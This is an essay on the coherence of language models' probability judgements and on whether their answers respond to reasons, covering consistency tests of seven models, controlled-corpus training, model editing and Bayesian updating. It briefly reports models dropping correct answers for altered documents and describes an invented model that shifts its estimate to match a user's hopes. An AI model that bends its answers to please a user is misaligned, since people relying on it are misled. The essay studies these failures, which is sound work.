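LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives consistency a different role in its proposed Scientist AI. As *Latent Coherence* describes it, this system would estimate how likely statements are, including statements about hidden causes, and would not pursue goals in the world. Its training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it has to judge a claim in a newspaper that may be careful or careless. It can estimate the probability of the claim directly, or it can go through the two possibilities:

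P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim given careful) + P(careless) × P(claim given careless)

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to the newspaper being careful, and gives the claim a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.4 if it isn't. The claim's overall probability should then be 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75, so a direct estimate of 0.6 would be inconsistent. But the training rewards more than consistency, because only one set of probabilities minimises the total penalty, the set a coherent thinker would reach by conditionalizing on the data. This rules out most coherent fictions, although misleading data could still lead such a thinker to a false conclusion.

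*Latent Coherence* also gives some evidence that inconsistency is a useful warning sign of error. It compared direct and indirect estimates from seven current models that had not had this training, using problems with known answers. In every model, the direct estimate tended to be further off when the two estimates disagreed more, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong.

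The disagreement between the two estimates did not show which one to correct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates were far apart, the indirect one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct estimates had smaller errors on average than the indirect ones. Training a model only to make its two estimates agree might therefore move the better estimate towards the worse one.

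Such training could also make inconsistency less useful as a sign of error. Two estimates that agree because a developer rewarded agreement are weaker evidence that either is right, just as two witnesses who tell the same story are less convincing if they rehearsed it together. Developers can limit this problem by keeping some kinds of consistency test out of training and using them only to look for errors.

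## How coherent current models are

The first tests of whether language models' probabilities are coherent drew on psychology. People often judge "A and B" more likely than A alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. As Peter Potash recounts in *Latent Coherence*, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths (2024) found the same patterns of error in language models when they prompted them about related events. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2023) used consistency to grade answers that nobody could check, and Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) did the same for forecasts, which they scored by how much a trader could profit from the conflicts between them.

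The strongest models now seem to pass the simplest of these tests. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial summed almost exactly to 1. Harder tests still reveal incoherence, and the amount depends on the model, the question and the method used to obtain the probabilities.

### Seven current models

In October 2026, Potash put the same 1,590 prompts to seven models. Each prompt contained some records about an invented situation and asked for one probability. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt says how often each source has been right before. Potash asked for the probability of closure directly. In separate conversations, he asked how likely it was that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, was careful, and how likely closure would be if the Gazette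 was careful and if it was careless. The correct answers fit together as follows:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

A model counts as coherent if its direct answer matches what its other answers imply by the law of total probability, even if it doesn't find these numbers.

Potash measured the gap between the two in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If a model's other answers implied 0.307 and it answered 0.35 directly, the gap would be about 0.20. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, while near 0 or 1 the same gap is a much smaller difference in probability. The results were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

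| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
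| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, had an average gap more than four times that of GPT-6.1 Sol.

A gap can have two causes. A model's answers may shift with the wording of a question, or its judgments may really conflict. To separate these, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". If the three gaps for an item are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they average to zero and the model is merely unstable on that item. If they are +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2, the conflict survives rewording. Potash calculated the persistent gap as

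persistent gap = √(average of r² − σ²/3)

where r is an item's gap averaged over the three wordings and σ is the rewording noise, the typical variation between wordings. Without the subtraction, even a coherent model would seem to have a persistent gap, because three noisy gaps rarely average to exactly zero.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent gap is more than twice as large. Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers would remove most of GLM's incoherence, but Gemini's would remain. DeepSeek's persistent gap can exceed its average gap because it was almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently incoherent on a few. The intervals are wide because there were only 83 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, may have no persistent incoherence, or slightly more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

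This method assumes that a model's real judgment is its average across different wordings. Keeling and Street would want an independent reason to believe this.

The models had little trouble with simple items that stated every number, where their average gaps were at most 0.055. They did worst on claims built from several linked parts, for example that a company is an American publisher, that it publishes a certain author, and that this author writes about the Cold War. When such items described the reliability of their sources only in words, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

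A few failures had a clear explanation. In one item, technicians had chosen a slow or a fast charging method for each of 300 batteries, but used the slow one more often on the production line with better batteries. Potash asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the proportion of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity. It correctly answered the separate questions about each line, and those answers implied 0.605.

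Within each model, answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with a gap of 0.1 or less. However, GPT-6.1 Sol had only two answers with a gap above 0.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four.

The length of a model's reasoning did not predict its coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but that comparison is weak because the models differ in many other ways. Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within the same model. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were no more or less coherent than the others, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning reduces violations of expected utility theory. The two findings are compatible because Potash's models all reasoned before answering, so he compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not reasoning with none.

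The prompt for each item supplied all the evidence, which concerned invented people, companies and machines. The test therefore measures how well models combine information they have just read, rather than whether they have inherited contradictions from their training text.

### Other readouts, other results

Potash used the numbers that models state. Li, He and Li compared two readouts of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and also tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. Most were about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1.

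The sum of Jev's probabilities for a claim and its denial missed 1 by 0.064 on average, and the sum of Qwen's stated probabilities missed by 0.122. When the researchers instead used Qwen's probabilities for the tokens "yes" and "no", the sum missed by 0.293. This method is very close to the simplified form of the Minimal Assent Connection that Hofweber and colleagues recommend for practical use. If it measures Qwen's credences, they are about as incoherent as credences of 0.4 in a claim and 0.3 in its denial.

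Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both a label and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs. The two "yes" probabilities therefore usually summed to less than 1, averaging about 0.74, while the probabilities Qwen stated summed to slightly more than 1, at about 1.05. The two readouts can't both accurately measure the same credences. Neither alone shows that Qwen's beliefs are incoherent to that degree, especially as the researchers had turned off the model's written reasoning.

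Jev was more coherent but still made a systematic error. When the researchers asked about one label at a time, its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 instead of 1. They also asked every question twice and found that random variation could explain only about a fifth of its average violation of coherence. Jev's developer advertises it as calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be true. But calibration is an average over many claims, so a calibrated system can still give 70% to one claim and 60% to its denial.

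A model can also look consistent because it rarely answers "yes". *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) tested four small models on 204 logic problems, asking whether a conclusion followed from the premises and then whether its denial did. A model violated the norm when its two probabilities of "yes" summed to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B's sum exceeded 1 by only 0.025 on average, but it clearly favoured the conclusion or its denial in just 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B did so in 79.4% of them, but violated the norm on every one.

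Mohammad and Hasan call the first model's consistency "vacuous". That is a little too strong, because the problem set includes cases where neither the conclusion nor its denial follows from the premises, so answering no to both questions is correct. Li, He and Li avoided this difficulty by asking whether a label was correct, so that exactly one of each pair of answers had to be yes. Mohammad and Hasan tested four models, all tiny by current standards, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their result is mainly useful as a warning against ranking models by how rarely they contradict themselves.

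### Facts stored in the weights

Testing what a model has learned from its training text requires facts that the prompt does not supply. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 12 openly available models of 3 to 72 billion parameters in this way. They used simple claims about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, such as the claim that Surat is in India. Some claims were about invented things and were neither true nor false. The researchers probed the models' internal activity to estimate how far each model represented a claim as true, false or neither. They used another probe to do the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, p".

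The researchers checked whether the estimates for x, for p and for "Given x, p" could all belong to one coherent set of probabilities. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs passed exactly. But the test leaves almost no room for error. It uses a logic in which "Given x, p" is neither true nor false when x is false. If a model is certain that x isn't false, the three numbers for "Given x, p" must equal the three numbers for p exactly. Two separate probe readings will almost never agree that precisely, whatever the model believes.

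Making the models' estimates coherent typically required adjusting each number by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 points for medicines and 6.2 points for words. By this measure, the models were nearly coherent about cities and somewhat less so about medicines and words. Some of the measured incoherence may come from the probe itself.

Dies and colleagues also measured how stable each belief was. They put "Given" and another claim that the model didn't reject before the belief, and calculated the share of such claims that left it strong enough to still count as a belief. The average share in the typical model was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Surat's location normally has no bearing on Oslo's, so one would expect a coherent thinker to score close to 1 on cities. When a simulated user kept disagreeing, the model's support for less stable beliefs moved more than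 its support for stable beliefs of equal strength in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and reference works agree on most of these claims. Contested claims are a harder test. The clearest sign of incoherence in recent models comes from Chupilkin, who found that answers about the war in Ukraine leaned the same way in every language but much more strongly in some than in others.

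### Irrationality or fidelity to the corpus

Hofweber and colleagues argue that even a conclusive test showing that a chatbot has inconsistent beliefs would not show that it is irrational. On their view, a chatbot must both be truthful and model its training text. If that text is inconsistent, the chatbot's inconsistent beliefs may mean that it is failing to be truthful or that it is modeling the text correctly. They think it is hard to tell which is the case for present models.

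Hofweber and colleagues propose controlling the training text. If developers trained a model only on consistent text, the text could not be the cause of any contradictions in the model's beliefs. If the text were slightly inconsistent, they could compare the model's incoherence with that of the text. Nobody can do this with a corpus from the web. Hofweber and colleagues note that even checking a large set of simple logical formulas for consistency can take an impractical amount of computation, and ordinary language is harder to check. They conclude that researchers will probably have to build artificial corpora.

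Potash's items were about invented things, such as the Soustiakloun textile plant, so the models could not have learned contradictory claims about them from their training data. They might still have learned bad habits of reasoning from people. Haiku's direct answers about linked claims tended to be higher than its other answers implied, as one would expect if it had learned the conjunction fallacy. But Gemini's tended to be lower. If both models had simply copied a common human error, their answers should have deviated in the same direction.

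The pattern of a model's contradictions can also help show whether it is reproducing disagreements in its corpus. If it is, it should contradict itself most where authors disagree, and along the same lines. GPT-4's answers about Crimea fit this well, since they divided by language as the Russian and Ukrainian press do. Qwen's tendency to reject both a label and its denial does not fit. No dispute between authors would lead a model to answer "no" to both, though Qwen may have learned from its text that "no" is a common reply to questions of this form.

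Knowing exactly what caused a contradiction would not excuse it, since a corpus can explain a model's belief without exempting that belief from coherence norms. Knowing the cause would be more useful to developers. Contradictions from the corpus might call for different text or more post-training on disputed subjects, while failures to combine information call for better reasoning.

### A model trained on a controlled corpus

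Hase, Hofweber and colleagues built a corpus of the kind this diagnosis requires. They took facts about real people and things from Wikidata, an open database, and wrote them as short sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They then added noise by drawing the stated value for each person and property at random several times, so the corpus might give Arthur Green more than one place of education, but they kept one value the most frequent. They also linked some properties, so that where a person studied, for instance, made some occupations more likely than others. Other sentences joined claims with "and" or "or", negated them, or called them true or false. The finished corpus had 204 million tokens and covered 100,000 facts.

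Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text, and it learned over 90% of the facts. They also fitted a statistical model to the corpus, which counted how often each claim occurred and calculated the probability that an ideal Bayesian reader should assign to it. This gave them a correct probability for every claim given the training text, which tests of commercial models lack.

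The language model's probabilities were far from coherent. The sum of its probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by 0.22 on average. It violated the probability laws for "and" by 0.34 and for "or" by 0.21. Its most probable answer was usually right, but its probabilities differed from the Bayesian reader's by 0.23 to 0.24 on average.

Hofweber and colleagues describe this work more favourably, saying that the model's probabilities "track the degree of incoherence in the training data". They take this to suggest that norms of rationality are effective in language models. The figures don't support their description. The main experiment trains one model on one corpus, so it can't show that a model's incoherence rises and falls with the incoherence of its text. The model's probabilities also differ from those the text supports by an average of 0.23, which is not close tracking.

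If the model had matched the incoherence of its corpus perfectly, that would show, by the argument Hofweber and colleagues use to set up the problem, that it was meeting the requirement to model its training text. It would not show that the model was responding to the rival norm of rationality. A norm of coherence would be effective if the model turned out more coherent than its text.

The experiment also doesn't test the kind of model to which Hofweber and colleagues apply the norm. The 83-million-parameter model had no post-training for truthfulness, so on their account it is arational, and its error of 0.22 is not irrational. It is also unclear whether the model had contradictory opinions about anything. Hase and colleagues observe that it doesn't seem to have learned what "not", "and" and "or" mean, though they add that a larger model might do better. A model that doesn't understand "not"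 can produce a sentence and its negation without contradicting itself.

A more informative experiment would train two models on a consistent corpus and two on an inconsistent version of it, then train one model from each pair further for truthfulness. If the models trained on the inconsistent corpus were much less coherent than the others before this further training but equally coherent after it, the corpus would have caused the contradictions and the truthfulness training would have removed them. If all four models stayed incoherent, the corpus would not be the main problem. Researchers would also have to show that the models understood negation, since otherwise the test would measure their vocabulary.

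### Changing a belief by editing the model

Hase and colleagues built their corpus mainly to study model editing. In one case, they trained their model to say that the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. In their invented world, this changed her likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not change her occupation.

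Edits rarely spread to the beliefs that depended on them. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the edited model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. Before the edit, it had answered 97% of the same questions correctly, so it probably kept giving its old answers. Its average distance from the ideal reader's probabilities on these questions rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The edit did little damage elsewhere, as the error on negations rose only from 0.22 to 0.23.

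Outside an invented world, it is often unclear what an edit to a model should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could revise its beliefs to conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian or that both come from somewhere else. The right conclusion depends on what the model already believes. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on editing that took these background beliefs into account. Their own test avoids the problem because they calculated the correct probabilities in advance.

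They also doubt that the usual way of editing could ever produce rational revision. An editor briefly trains the model to complete one sentence in a new way, but nothing in the model's earlier training taught it to treat such a change as new information and infer what follows. This adds another possible cause to the diagnostic problem. An edit might fail to spread because of the editing method, because the model is generally unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or because it is still modeling the original corpus.

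### Whether a prompt can be evidence

Hofweber and colleagues think that conditionalization, the standard norm for changing credences, doesn't yet apply to language models, even those post-trained for truthfulness, because nobody has explained what would count as such a model's evidence. People get evidence by observing the world or communicating with others. A language model has no perception. Adding a camera might provide something like it, but Hofweber and colleagues want a clearer account of how this would work.

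However, by their own description, people can get evidence from what others tell them, and a model that reads a user's report seems to be in a similar position. A doctor who learns a patient's test results by email has evidence about the patient, though she has observed nothing herself. The same email still seems to be evidence when someone pastes it into a chatbot conversation.

Whether a model changes its beliefs when it reads the email depends on what counts as the believer. If the believer is the conversation, or the Assistant as it exists in that conversation, it had one credence before the email and has another afterwards, so the norm for changing beliefs applies directly. If the believer is the network, its beliefs haven't changed, because its weights are the same, but its answer after reading the email should still match the conditional credence implied by its answers without it.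 This norm concerns credences at a single time, and is the kind Hofweber and colleagues already accept. Potash tested something similar when he asked models to suppose that they had learned, from a completely reliable check, that the Gazette was careful.

The reply is stronger for pretrained models. A report in the prompt is evidence about what kind of page such a model is continuing, and the page need not be true. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models adjust their probabilities more consistently with the theorem when given new evidence. A model could achieve this just by getting better at predicting the writing of people who take evidence into account.

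Post-trained models often update their probabilities badly when they answer immediately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify an unknown protein in invented worlds by choosing experiments and updating their probabilities after each result. The researchers created the worlds and set the starting probabilities, so they could calculate the right answer at every step. Without written reasoning, models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In worlds too complex for an exact calculation, they came close to the right probabilities if they could also run code.

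In the courtroom simulations of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), both large and small models departed from Bayesian updating even when the prompt told them to use it. Large models could also imitate several biased ways of updating when the researchers described them, including a kind of motivated reasoning. This makes it harder to say that any one way of updating is the model's own, since a model that fits Bayes' rule well might also be imitating it.

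Bayesian updating also requires more than moving in the right direction. A thinker has to give old evidence its proper weight. Suppose someone begins with no idea how biased a coin is. If it has landed heads k times in n tosses, her credence in heads on the next toss should be

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and another head raises it to 0.6. The credence is also 0.5 after 20 heads in 40 tosses, but another head raises it only to about 0.51. Equal credences can therefore differ in how far the same evidence should move them.

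Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models respect this difference. They gave nine openly available models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses. Sometimes the model saw every toss in order, and sometimes it saw only the totals. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model:

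weight = 16 × (effect of the old tosses on the estimate) / (effect of the new tosses)

Here each effect is how much the model's estimate changes when the proportion of heads in those tosses changes. An ideal observer counts the old proportion four times as much as the new one, because there were four times as many old tosses as new ones, so the weight is 64.

The models were often far from 64. Their weights ranged from 20 to 53 when they saw every toss, and from 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. The largest models were no closer to the right value than the smallest. The order of the tosses is irrelevant to a coin's bias, so both versions contain the same evidence, and a thinker who conditionalizes would treat them alike.

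The difference nearly disappeared when the model first wrote out its reasoning, including the counts. The same 64 tosses were then worth between 58 and 67 new ones, whichever version the model had seen. If a model miscounted, its answer followed its written count rather than the tosses in the prompt.

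## Whether outputs with this origin can be responses to reasons

The coin experiments tested whether a model's numbers were consistent with each other and whether its estimate moved by the right amount when the tosses changed. A model can pass every test of coherence and still fail the second test. For someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, it may matter more that its answers change with the evidence than that they are consistent.

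The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The same distinction applies to beliefs. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, imagines two students, Anna and Barry, who have done exceptionally well in a course and believe that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her marks, but Barry believes it because he hopes so, and his belief fits his evidence only by luck. We can add a third student, Clara, who also believes it out of hope but mentions her marks when a friend asks why she is so confident. Her marks are a good reason for the belief, but they are not why she holds it.

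Responding to a reason means being disposed to change one's attitude when that reason changes, because the reason bears on the matter. For example, if the professor admitted that he had mixed up the marks, Anna would become less confident, while Barry and Clara would not.

An invented case lets us apply this to a language model without worrying about what its corpus contained. Two countries, Orland and Sudmark, claim the island of Vesk. A user shows a model a treaty from 1921 in which Orland gives Vesk to Sudmark, and asks how likely it is that the island legally belongs to Sudmark. In another conversation, she adds proof that Orland never ratified the treaty. In yet another, she leaves out the proof but says that she grew up in Orland and would love Vesk to be part of it. Three imaginary models answer as follows:

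| What the user adds to the treaty | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Proof that Orland never ratified it | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Her hope that Vesk belongs to Orland | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Model A responds only to the evidence. Model B's first answer is sensible, but the model resembles Barry because it would have given the same answer without a valid treaty. Model C takes account of the missing ratification but is also swayed by the user's hope. If the user had stated an opinion instead, a small change in the answer might have been justified, because she might know something about the dispute. This complicates real tests of deference, which usually involve opinions.

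### Recognising a reason and acting on it

*Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012) develops an influential account of responsiveness to reasons as part of a theory of when people are responsible for what they do. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains the account's two parts, receptivity (the ability to recognise reasons) and reactivity (the ability to turn them into choices).

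Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She shows some receptivity to reasons if she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if she would have recognised this at $5 million and not at $6 million, her pattern of recognition would make no sense. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that her recognition of reasons follow an understandable pattern. Their requirement for reactivity, which is acting on the reasons she recognises, is weaker. She meets it if there is one possible situation in which she recognises a sufficient reason to do something else and does it for that reason.

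All of this concerns what the same kind of mechanism would do in other circumstances. For a person, this can only be a thought experiment, but researchers can rerun a language model with the same weights and settings and change only the prompt.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou came close to testing whether models respond to the strength of reasons. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and supplied documents in which they had altered the correct answer by a little or a lot. The models abandoned their own correct answers for the document's wrong ones more than 60% of the time, but did so less often when the altered value was further from the truth and when they had been more confident at the start. That is an understandable pattern, even if the models trusted the documents too much.

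A model can also recognise a reason and not act on it. GPT-4 mentioned the international recognition of Ukraine's claim and still answered "Russia". More generally, *Against Coercion* (2026) says that a language model can write a deep rational analysis yet remain passive in carrying it out. The paper still holds that current models arguably respond to reasons to some extent, since they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what their users want and why. It asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

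That last step needs more support. A good salesman tracks his customer's reasons for wanting a larger car without sharing them. Model C's drop to 0.4 depends on tracking the user's hopes, which is what makes its answer unreliable. But *Against Coercion* is right that responsiveness doesn't require superior intelligence, and a modest version of the claim is easy to accept because even model C responds to one reason.

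Todd and Tognazzini show why a modest standard may not be enough. They imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them except, inexplicably, yours. He slaps you to amuse a friend. If this pattern is understandable, Fischer and Ravizza have to hold him responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. If it is not understandable, then on their account Tony isn't responsible even when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Neither verdict seems right. One repair Todd and Tognazzini consider is to require that a person be able to recognise the actual reason he is ignoring.

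Language models could easily have blind spots like Tony's. A model might weigh documents well on almost every subject but ignore them when someone asks about Crimea in Russian. Calling the whole model "reasons-responsive" would describe most of its answers correctly but not the ones in dispute, so it is better to ask whether a particular answer responds to a particular reason.

### What an answer rests on

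The basing relation is philosophers' term for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. On the most common view, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives Alvin Plantinga's example of a belief causing another in the wrong way. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing that his leg hurts.

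Kevin McCain's solution, as the entry describes it, counts only direct causes. Roughly, a belief rests on a set of reasons if changing them would change the belief directly, rather than through some further cause, and if they are enough to produce the belief by themselves. On this account, a belief need not rest on everything it depends on. If Sally infers one claim from her evidence and a second claim from the first, her belief in the second depends on the evidence but rests only on the first claim. The same is often true of models that reason in writing. When a model miscounted the coin tosses, for example, its estimate rested on the written count and merely depended on the tosses.

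Other accounts require more than the right kind of cause. Ye proposes that the reason must cause the belief because the thinker believes the reason supports it. If Ye is right, model A's answer is based on the missing ratification only if the model represents the ratification as bearing on ownership. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists several alternatives, including one that appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs. Clara's case is a problem for that proposal, since she would defend her belief by mentioning her marks. The proposal would also make responding to reasons too easy for chatbots, which can defend almost anything.

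Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer is harder to judge. The lawyer's client has been accused of eight murders, and all the evidence indicates that he committed seven of them. The lawyer believes, on the basis of a tarot reading, that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it. He recognises that the argument is good, but his horror at the crimes is so strong that only the cards can keep him convinced. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer's belief comes solely from the cards. Marshall Swain sided with Lehrer, because the argument would have caused the belief if the cards had not.

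Researchers can remove a hint from a model's prompt and check whether the model still reaches the same answer. If it does, its reasoning may have been enough without the hint. If the answer changes, the argument the model wrote to defend the hinted answer did not produce that answer.

### The argument from origin

Everything so far concerns what a model does now. Some people think that its training already settles the matter. Their argument can be put like this:

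1. What a model outputs depends on how often the writers of its corpus made various claims in various contexts.
2. How often people have made a claim is not a reason to believe it.
3. So what a model outputs depends on something that is not a reason.
4. An output that depends on something that is not a reason is not a response to reasons.
5. So a model's outputs are not responses to reasons.

The argument that a model's outputs are not responses to reasons is more persuasive when its training text is contradictory. When nearly all writers agree and are right, an answer that follows the majority will look like one that follows the facts. On a disputed subject, developers might reverse the model's answer just by adding more pages from one side, without any new evidence.

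Keshet (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He maintains that language models only apply probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs, learned from data, and that reasons do not guide what they produce.

The first premise is true only if "depends on" means "depends partly on". An answer also depends on the prompt, on post-training, and apparently on how reliable a source was elsewhere in the corpus. Inferring that an answer merely reflects frequencies because it depends on them is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

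The second premise is also too simple, because the number of people who make a claim can be evidence for it. Suppose that ten people report independently on whether a bridge is open, that each is right 60% of the time, and that we start with no opinion. Seven say it is open and three say it is closed. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in one direction or the other, so the odds that the bridge is open are

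1.5⁷ / 1.5³ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5 to 1

We should then be about 84% sure that it is open. But if six of the seven copied the seventh, there is only one independent report on that side and three on the other. The odds fall to 1.5/1.5³, or about 0.44 to 1, and we should be only 31% sure. Counting claims is a way of responding to reasons when the claims are independent, but it is a bad mistake when they are copies. Web text contains many copies, and the complaint in the second premise would be fully justified against a model that treated them as independent.

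The fourth premise fails even if the others are true. We can explain why a thermostat turned on the heating by citing a fall in temperature or the electrician who connected it to the boiler, and both explanations can be correct. The electrician's work explains why the thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls, and the fall in temperature explains why it did so at six o'clock. In the same way, training may explain why a model lowers its estimate when it reads that a treaty was never ratified, while the missing ratification explains why it lowered its estimate about Vesk. A thermostat doesn't respond to reasons, so reacting to the right thing isn't enough, but the thermostat's history is not what disqualifies it.

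### When a history discredits a belief

Explaining what caused a belief does not necessarily discredit it, though people make a version of the argument from origin when they tell one another, "You just believe that because you were raised that way." White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of his belief and his reason for it.

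Other explanations are more troubling. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths and Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He worried that he accepted it only because he had gone to Oxford.

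Vavova holds that people should lose confidence in a belief influenced in this way to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She does not think every such influence discredits a belief, since hardly any belief would then survive. In one of her examples, you read some data about pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to push half of the participants towards a particular reading of the data, but they won't reveal which half. You can't reply that you must have been in the unaffected half because pet therapy works, since you may have misread the data that convinced you of this.

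A reader who gets one of GPT-4's answers about Crimea is in much the same position. If she learns that the answer changes with the language, she knows that at least one of the answers is wrong, assuming the question means the same thing in both languages. Unless she has independent reason to trust one language more, she should not be more than 50% sure of the answer she received. She can't restore her confidence by rereading the model's arguments, because it would also have produced arguments for the other answer in the other language.

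The same reasoning doesn't discredit everything a model says. Philosophers disagree about when a belief's history discredits it, but a common proposal is that it does when the thinker would have held the belief whether or not it was true. By that standard, the history of the corpus supports GPT-4's belief that Yalta is in Crimea, if it has one. If Yalta had been somewhere else, mapmakers, travel writers and residents would have written different things, and the model would have learned them. But state media would probably have made the same claims about who owns Crimea whatever the treaties contained, which counts against an answer that merely repeats them.

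A belief's bad history can also matter less than how the believer would now respond to evidence. Vavova mentions someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. Suppose instead that she doesn't know about the hypnosis, but reads in an atlas that the capital is Augusta and changes her mind. The hypnotist gave her the belief but left her able to respond to evidence about it. If the hypnosis had also made her reject every atlas, her belief would not be responsive to reasons.

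Take Nina, who grew up in Crimea with a grandmother who called it Russian and a teacher who called it Ukrainian. As a child, she sided with her grandmother because she heard that claim more often. At thirty, she studies the treaties and would change her mind if their terms turned out to be different. It would be unfair to tell her that her opinion is still only her grandmother's. We could fairly say that of someone whose opinion never changed, whatever she read.

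Nina's reading changes her permanently, whereas a document in a prompt does not change a language model's weights. If the network is the believer, its answers can therefore respond to reasons, such as those in the document, while its stored opinions do not.

The other difference is more serious. A pretrained model may lower its estimate only because careful writers usually do so at such points. Such a model would still state that Vesk belongs to Sudmark when continuing a page of Sudmark propaganda, so it isn't responding to the missing ratification as a reason. Post-training that rewards accurate answers can change this, for the same reason it can make truth the standard for a model's states.

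### Pattern matching

Even after post-training, a model may react to evidence because the prompt resembles thousands of others in which a similar sentence preceded a similar answer. Millière and Buckner describe a careful version of this objection, in which models do more than repeat stored text but succeed only on tasks close enough to their training examples. Sceptics point to models that solve advanced mathematics problems but fail on altered versions of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

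Human reasoning also depends on familiar content. Millière and Buckner report that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and that Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in language models. If people can reason despite this tendency, a model's mistakes with unfamiliar content cannot show that it never reasons.

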